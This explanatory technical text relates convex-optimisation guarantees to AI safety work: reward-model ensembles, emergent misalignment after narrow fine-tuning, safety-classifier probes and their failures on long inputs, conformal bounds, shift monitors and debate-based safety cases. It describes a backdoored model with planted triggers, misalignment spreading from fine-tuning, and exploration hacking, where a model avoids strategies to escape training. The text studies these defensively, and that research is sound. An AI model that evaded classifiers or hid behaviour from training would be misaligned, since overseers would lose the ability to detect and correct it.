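The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the single-solution guarantee, which applies only to runs that reach the minimum of a strongly convex loss. A better test would add a ridge penalty of strength $m=0.001$ to the loss and train each layer until its gradient norm is at most 0.000001. The bound $\|\nabla f(w)\|/m$ would then place each layer's weights within 0.001 of the solution, so any two layers would be within 0.002 of each other, whatever their starting weights.

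The spread in scores can still be useful for training policies. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) set a larger penalty for departing from the reference policy on responses where ten reward models disagree more. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this penalty and 80 with an ordinary one, and used a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. With their penalty, 5 per cent of policies did worse than the reference, compared with 29 per cent with the ordinary one, and the average reward was about the same.

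Such methods need enough reward models to estimate the variance. In simulations with a known true reward, Banerjee and colleagues found that an estimate from five models worked reasonably well, but using an estimate from three was worse than ignoring the variance. With the three-model estimate, the policy did worse than the reference in 5.2 per cent of cases, against 3.4 per cent without any estimate. Like an ordinary ensemble, these methods do not protect against mistakes that all the reward models share.

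### Narrow and general misalignment

Underspecification also occurs when developers fine-tune a language model. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or to behave badly in general, and both would fit the training data. Researchers call the general outcome emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites studies that found it in models of different families and sizes, even when fine-tuning trained only a very small set of added weights. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow data have such broad effects.

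One possible explanation is that the loss has two separate minima, one narrow and one general, and training usually falls into the general one. But training can favour the general solution without separate minima. Let $g$ be a weight that makes all answers worse and $n$ a weight that makes only medical answers worse. Suppose that on medical questions their combined effect is $sg+n$, where $s$ measures how strongly the general weight acts, and that the data call for an effect of 1. The loss is

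$$\tfrac12(sg+n-1)^2 .$$

The loss is convex, and its minimisers form a straight line. This line includes the narrow solution $g=0$, $n=1$ and the general solution $g=1/s$, $n=0$, both with zero loss. From $g=n=0$, gradient descent with small steps ends at a mixture in which the general weight $g$ produces a fraction $s^2/(s^2+1)$ of the effect, which is half when $s=1$ and 90 per cent when $s=3$. Training therefore strongly favours the general solution only because the general weight has a larger effect, although no barrier separates the two solutions.

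*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) searched for alternative local minima in one narrow medical fine-tuning task by varying the learning schedule. It found no strong runs that were better aligned on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. This is some evidence, though not strong, against a second, narrower minimum that ordinary training can easily reach. A narrow solution might still exist but be reachable only with a different loss, such as one that also penalises changes in the answers to non-medical questions.

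Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The outcome therefore depends partly on the starting model, as do the values that reward models inherit. In the example, a different starting model could mean a different $s$ or a different starting point, and neither requires separate minima.

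Several findings would count against separate minima:

- There is a path between the narrow and the general solution along which the training loss does not rise, as in mode connectivity.
- A run that starts at the narrow solution drifts to the general one with very small steps while its loss keeps falling. The narrow solution was then not a local minimum in the first place.
- The difference between the two outcomes disappears when researchers change how they measure misalignment.

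The first two tests must use the same data and the same loss throughout. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few well-behaved training examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once. With lengths equalised, further fine-tuning could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Each switch involved new training data and therefore a new loss, so these cycles cannot show whether any single loss has two minima.

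Misalignment is hard to measure, too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites a 2026 study in which the measured amount of misalignment changed substantially when researchers scored the same outputs with different judges or thresholds. The usual measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, so a model that looks broadly misaligned may partly just be worse at answering questions. Researchers need to check that two runs produced models that behave differently before asking whether the runs ended at different minima.

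## Safety classifiers: proofs, tests and results in use

A safety classifier can have a convex training loss if it is a linear probe, but not if it is a whole neural network. With a suitable penalty, all four convex guarantees hold for the probe. But users care more about how often a classifier misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones than about its training loss. Tests can bound these error rates whether or not training was convex.

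### Probes with a weight penalty

Let $x_i$ be the activations for training prompt $i$, with a 1 appended so that the weights include a constant term. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the prompt is harmful and $-1$ if it is harmless. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty minimises

$$f(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-y_iw^\top x_i}\big)+\frac m2\|w\|^2 .$$

As with a linear reward model, the penalty makes this loss strongly convex with constant $m$.

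If $m=0.01$ and the activations are scaled so that no $x_i$ is longer than 2, the curvature is at most 1.01 and gradient descent cuts the excess loss by a factor of a million in about 1,400 steps. If training stops with a gradient norm of 0.00001, the excess loss is at most five billionths and the weights are within 0.001 of the only solution. Each prompt's score is then within 0.002 of its exact score, the one that solution would give. Two people who train this probe on the same data to the same precision can therefore disagree only about prompts whose exact scores are within 0.002 of the threshold.

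None of this shows how the probe will do on different data. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained ridge-penalised probes on a small GPT-2 model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. Ramjee had planted two triggers in the model. The first made its reasoning immoral but left its answers acceptable, and the answers became harmful only when both triggers were present. The probes learned to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second. Ramjee then tested whether they could distinguish prompts with only the first trigger from prompts with none, although the answers looked alike.

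The probe on the first of six reasoning vectors fell from 97.2 to 89.4 per cent accuracy. The probe on the sixth fell from 88.7 to 58.3 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The convex guarantees apply equally to both probes, so no one could have used them to predict which one would transfer.

### Separable data without a penalty

Activations often have thousands of dimensions, and a probe with more dimensions than training examples can usually separate the two classes perfectly. Without a penalty, the loss then has no minimum at finite weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes instead. For almost all separable data sets, the weights after $t$ steps are

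$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\text{a bounded remainder},$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector for which $y_i\hat w^\top x_i\ge1$ on every example. Its direction puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This is the widest-margin direction, which support vector machines compute directly.

An example's influence on the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score moves further to the correct side of the boundary, so eventually only the examples closest to the boundary have much influence, and they determine its final direction.

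Gradient descent approaches this direction very slowly. The loss falls like $1/t$, but the error in the direction falls only like $1/\log t$, so halving it means squaring the number of steps. Suppose that a harmful prompt has activations $(1,0)$, a harmless one has $(0,-0.5)$, and there is no constant term. The widest-margin direction is $(1,2)$. Starting from zero with a step size of 1, gradient descent on the sum of the two losses gives roughly these values:

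| Steps | Loss | $w_2/w_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 0.000005 | 1.8 |
| 1 trillion | 0.000000000005 | 1.9 |

The probe classifies both training prompts correctly from the first step. But it flags a new prompt with activations $(1,-0.6)$ as harmful only while $w_2/w_1$ is below $5/3$. It flags this prompt after 100 steps and stops flagging it after about 4,000. With a ridge penalty, the choice of $m$ determines whether the probe flags the prompt, because the ratio is near 0.5 with a very strong penalty and near 2 with a very weak one.

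*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, a 2023 paper, shows that gradient descent still tends to the widest-margin direction at constant step sizes large enough to make the loss oscillate. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) prove that steps that grow as the gradient shrinks can improve the convergence rate to $\log t/\sqrt t$ for a closely related loss. Adam, however, can lead to a different direction, as Soudry and colleagues point out, and many probes are trained with AdamW.

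### Probes that stop short of the minimum

Even when a loss is convex, a training run can end too early. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of probe at Google DeepMind. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. On twelve public data sets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier research, also a linear classifier, scored about 0.95. On one set of ethical judgements, the probe scored 0.67 and logistic regression scored 0.99.

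Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings chosen for probes with at least ten times as many weights. They ran AdamW for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001, which lets each weight move by only about 0.1.

They also trained every probe with 100 seeds. On the public data sets, picking the best seed instead of a median one raised the linear probe's AUROC by 0.014, more than for any other design. Every step used the full training set, so batch noise cannot explain the variation between seeds. It probably arose because training stopped early, as with the ten scoring layers on one frozen model.

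On the study's main task, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, the linear probe's results varied least between seeds, though the best non-linear designs were more accurate. The probe's weighted test error was 0.064 for the median seed and 0.061 for the best. One non-linear design had errors of 0.076 for the median seed and 0.022 for the best, but the seed that did best on validation data had a test error of 0.045.

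### Long inputs and conversations

The probes for the cyberattack task read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They were trained on 3,175 prompts, almost all short. Some test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and others were conversations that became harmful only after several turns. The table shows error rates in per cent for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to classify the inputs.

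| Classifier | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful inputs missed | Harmful conversations missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention in short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
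| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

The two linear probes are trained in the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores afterwards and in the corresponding threshold. Yet one misses nearly every long harmful input, while the other misses fewer than one in fifty. A certificate that training had reached the minimum would apply to both probes, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

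Averaging token scores fails on long inputs because it dilutes the signal. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and all others score $-1$. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but about $-0.999$ in an input of 900,000 tokens, where it would be $-1$ without the harmful tokens.

Taking the highest score avoids dilution but causes more false alarms, because a long input has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering the alarm, a harmless input of 900,000 tokens would trigger it 59 per cent of the time.

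The attention probes learn which tokens to weight most heavily. They contain a small ReLU network, so their training is not convex. Restricting the attention to windows of ten tokens and taking the highest window score solved most of the problem with long inputs. Training on long inputs worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute. No probe did best on every kind of input, and the small test sets make some comparisons uncertain. For example, all the rates for harmless conversations are multiples of 1/61, so they probably come from 61 conversations.

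A probe that needs little compute can also pass uncertain cases to a model that needs more. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8 per cent of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products.

### Anthropic's probes and retrained layers

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), compares linear probes on a large language model with two kinds of non-convex training, retraining the model's last layers and fine-tuning smaller models as separate classifiers. The comparison used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. Retraining the last transformer layer is not convex because that layer contains several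 matrices and non-linear functions, whereas a probe has a single linear layer.

Retraining one layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that needs 25 per cent of the large model's computation. A probe that took the highest moving average needed almost no extra computation and performed between classifiers that need 2 and 9 per cent. Another probe, which used an average instead, did worse than the smallest separate classifier. Retraining up to 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one, and the differences were within the variation between three runs with different data orders.

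The models with only a few retrained layers had a much higher validation loss than fully trained models that did equally well on the new test inputs. Choosing the classifier with the lowest loss on familiar data would therefore have been a poor way to find the one that worked best on new inputs. The researchers think the larger model's features generalise better to unfamiliar prompts.

Anthropic's later system uses a linear probe whose training loss is not convex. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wanted a probe that scores a conversation token by token and flags it only when harmful content appears. They weighted each token's loss by $e^{z_t}$, where $z_t$ is the token's score, and divided by the sum of these weights. The loss is non-convex because the token weights depend on the probe's parameters.

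Suppose a harmful conversation has two tokens with a single feature, valued 1 for one token and $-1$ for the other. A probe with weight $w$ then scores them $w$ and $-w$. The loss is 0.056 at both $w=3$ and $w=-3$ but 0.693 at the midpoint, $w=0$, so it is not convex in $w$. The probe can fit the label by treating either token as the harmful one.

Adding a harmless conversation whose only token has the feature value 0.1 creates a bad local minimum near $w=3$, where the total loss is about 0.91, compared with 0.05 at $w=-30$.

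Even so, the weighted loss worked better. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with a plain loss and with one that only smoothed the scores over neighbouring tokens, which keeps the loss convex. On a fixed set of harmful conversations, the plain loss performed worst and smoothing combined with weighting performed best.

Anthropic then ran the full system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal. The first version had refused 0.38 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the extra computation fell from 23.7 per cent to about 1 per cent.

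To find out how many harmful requests get through, Anthropic relied on people who tried to defeat the system, because the refusal rate in ordinary traffic doesn't measure this. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

### Bounds from held-out examples

Testing a classifier on independent harmful prompts can give a statistical guarantee. If the classifier misses a share $p$ of harmful prompts, the probability that it misses none of $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.1$ per cent and $n=3{,}000$, this is about 5 per cent. So if a classifier catches all 3,000, we can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. More generally, if it catches all $n$ prompts, the bound is roughly $3/n$.

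The calculation does not depend on the training method, so it applies equally to a convex probe and a network stuck in a bad local minimum. It requires a random sample from the same source as future prompts, correct labels, and a classifier chosen without looking at the test results. If developers use the test set to pick the best of 100 seeds, a simple correction raises the bound for 3,000 cases from 0.1 to about 0.25 per cent.

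Three of the probes in the Gemini study missed none of the long harmful inputs. Judging by the reported percentages, there were probably 231 such inputs, which gives an upper bound of about 1.3 per cent on the miss rate. The true bound is probably higher, because the researchers placed harmful requests at several positions in long texts, and inputs that share a request are not independent. The same three probes flagged between 6.5 and 82 per cent of long harmless inputs.

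The bound does not apply to Anthropic's 198,000 attempts, because people choose their next attempt after seeing how the last one went, and future attackers may try attacks that no tester thought of.

Tests can also miss errors on rare styles of prompt, as they can in a reward model with a low average error. If one harmful prompt in 10,000 is written in a style the classifier always misses, a random sample of 3,000 harmful prompts has a 74 per cent chance of containing none in that style. The bound is still correct, but it gives no protection against someone who always uses that style.

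### Conformal prediction

Conformal methods turn a classifier's scores into a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. They start with labelled calibration examples that played no part in training. The error on each example is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For 90 per cent coverage with 999 examples, the threshold is the 900th smallest error. For a new prompt, the set includes every label whose error would be no larger than the threshold. If the set contains both labels or neither, the system can refer the prompt to a person to decide.

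The proof requires only that the new example and the calibration examples be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The new example's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 900. A poor classifier gets the same coverage as a good one but returns both labels more often.

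Coverage is an average over all prompts, so it can be misleading when harmful ones are rare. If 1 per cent of prompts are harmful, a system can miss all of them and still have 99 per cent coverage. Calibrating on harmful prompts alone avoids this. Coverage of 99.9 per cent then needs at least 999 harmful examples. The test bound needs 3,000 because it gives 95 per cent confidence about one particular classifier, whereas conformal coverage is also an average over the calibration sets one might have drawn.

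### When the inputs change

Both methods fail if future prompts come from a different source, so *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether a monitor can detect the change without labels. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with scores from ordinary traffic. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) passes a threshold.

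Leong tested four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, on five kinds of change. Each of the 800 runs began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 altered ones, most of them harmful. In 86.8 per cent of runs, the monitor raised the alarm only after the switch and gave no alarm on a separate stream of harmless prompts. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 altered prompts on average to raise the alarm. False alarms occurred on 2 to 9.5 per cent of the harmless streams, depending on the classifier. They were 5.4 times as common on more varied traffic unless Leong recalibrated the threshold.

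These results come from a single-author preprint whose latest version makes nineteen corrections, though the main detection rate hardly changed. The test was easier than real use because the switch replaced all the harmless traffic at once. In simulations with mixed traffic, altered prompts had to make up at least 20 per cent of the total before the monitor detected them 80 per cent of the time. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, and the classifier may be no less accurate than before. When the new inputs were mostly harmful prompts that one classifier wrongly scored as safe, the monitor on that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

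Conformal coverage dropped sharply after some of these changes. For one fine-tuned classifier, it fell from 91 per cent to 39.5 per cent on paraphrased harmful prompts. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the paraphrased prompts were harmful, so this drop combines the effects of changing the labels and changing the wording.

In theory, giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs can restore coverage. This requires an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become, which Leong obtained with logistic regression trained to tell old activations from new ones. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the two groups perfectly and every calibration example got the same minimum weight, so the correction had almost no effect. The regression's ridge penalty guaranteed a unique solution, but there were only a few hundred examples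 in up to 4,096 dimensions. Reducing the activations to 32 dimensions first raised Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5 to 88.5 per cent on one kind of change.

### Certificates around a single input

A robustness certificate proves that a classifier's decision stays the same for every input within some distance of a given one. This is easy to prove for a linear probe with weight vector $w$, because if the activations move by at most $r$, the score changes by at most $r\|w\|$, so a score further than that from the threshold cannot cross it. But users change the text rather than the activations, so a full certificate would also need to bound how far a change in the text can move the activations through the whole language model.

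Convex relaxation is one way to obtain such bounds for networks. Suppose that a ReLU unit's total $t$ could lie anywhere between $l<0$ and $u>0$. Its output is $\max(0,t)$, whose graph is bent and therefore not a convex set. The method replaces the graph with the triangle

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge t,\qquad h\le\frac{u\,(t-l)}{u-l}.$$

Doing this for every unit turns the search for the lowest possible score into a linear program. The true outputs all lie inside the triangles, so if the program's minimum is above the threshold, no permitted change can lower the real score below it.

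The triangles also include outputs that the network cannot produce, so the method can fail to certify a safe decision. Suppose the score is 0.3 plus the output of one unit minus the output of an identical unit, and both totals range from $-1$ to 1. The real score is always 0.3, but the relaxation treats the units separately. At $t=0$ it allows an output of 0 for the first unit and 0.5 for the second, which gives a score of $-0.2$. In deeper networks, such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

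In 2018, Wong and Kolter used this kind of relaxation to train a digit classifier whose error provably stays below 5.8 per cent even if every pixel changes by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Later tools combined relaxations with a search over which units are on or off, and handled image networks with millions of weights. For text, researchers have certified small transformers against changes to a word or two. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion weights, and rewriting a whole prompt changes far more words than such certificates cover.

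### What safety cases assume

Developers can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a whole system is safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes two safety case sketches by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. One is an argument that a model lacks the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks. The other is a control argument, meaning an argument that safeguards around the model would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. Both rely mainly on test results, and neither depends on training having reached a global minimum.

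A third sketch does depend on where training ends. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI system that does research inside an AI company. Developers train it through debates in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge decides who wins. The argument has four steps:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
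2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Buhl and colleagues call their sketch of a safety case based on debate the first whose central evidence is a theory of training rather than test results. They expect debaters to approach equilibrium with enough training, because training rewards good play.

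Convex theory offers limited guarantees for training two players against each other, because gradient descent can fail even in simple games. Suppose one player chooses $a$ to minimise $ab$ and the other chooses $b$ to maximise it. The game is convex in $a$ and concave in $b$, and its only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 139 steps. Other methods solve this game, but there is no general proof that they reach a global equilibrium when the players are neural networks.

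Exploration hacking is the obstacle that most concerns Buhl and colleagues. A model does this when it avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. They write that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to keep one debater fixed and train the other further against it. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence it was already playing well.

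This test resembles measuring the gap in a convex–concave game, where one could compute each player's best reply exactly and use it to bound the distance from equilibrium. With a network, the extra training may get stuck before it finds the best reply, so the test can reveal a large gap but cannot prove that the gap is small.

Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch can yet support a strong safety argument, and they suggest combining it with tests of the system's behaviour. Counting errors on held-out questions cannot simply replace the first step, because someone has to recognise each wrong answer, and debate is meant for systems whose answers people can no longer judge reliably without help.
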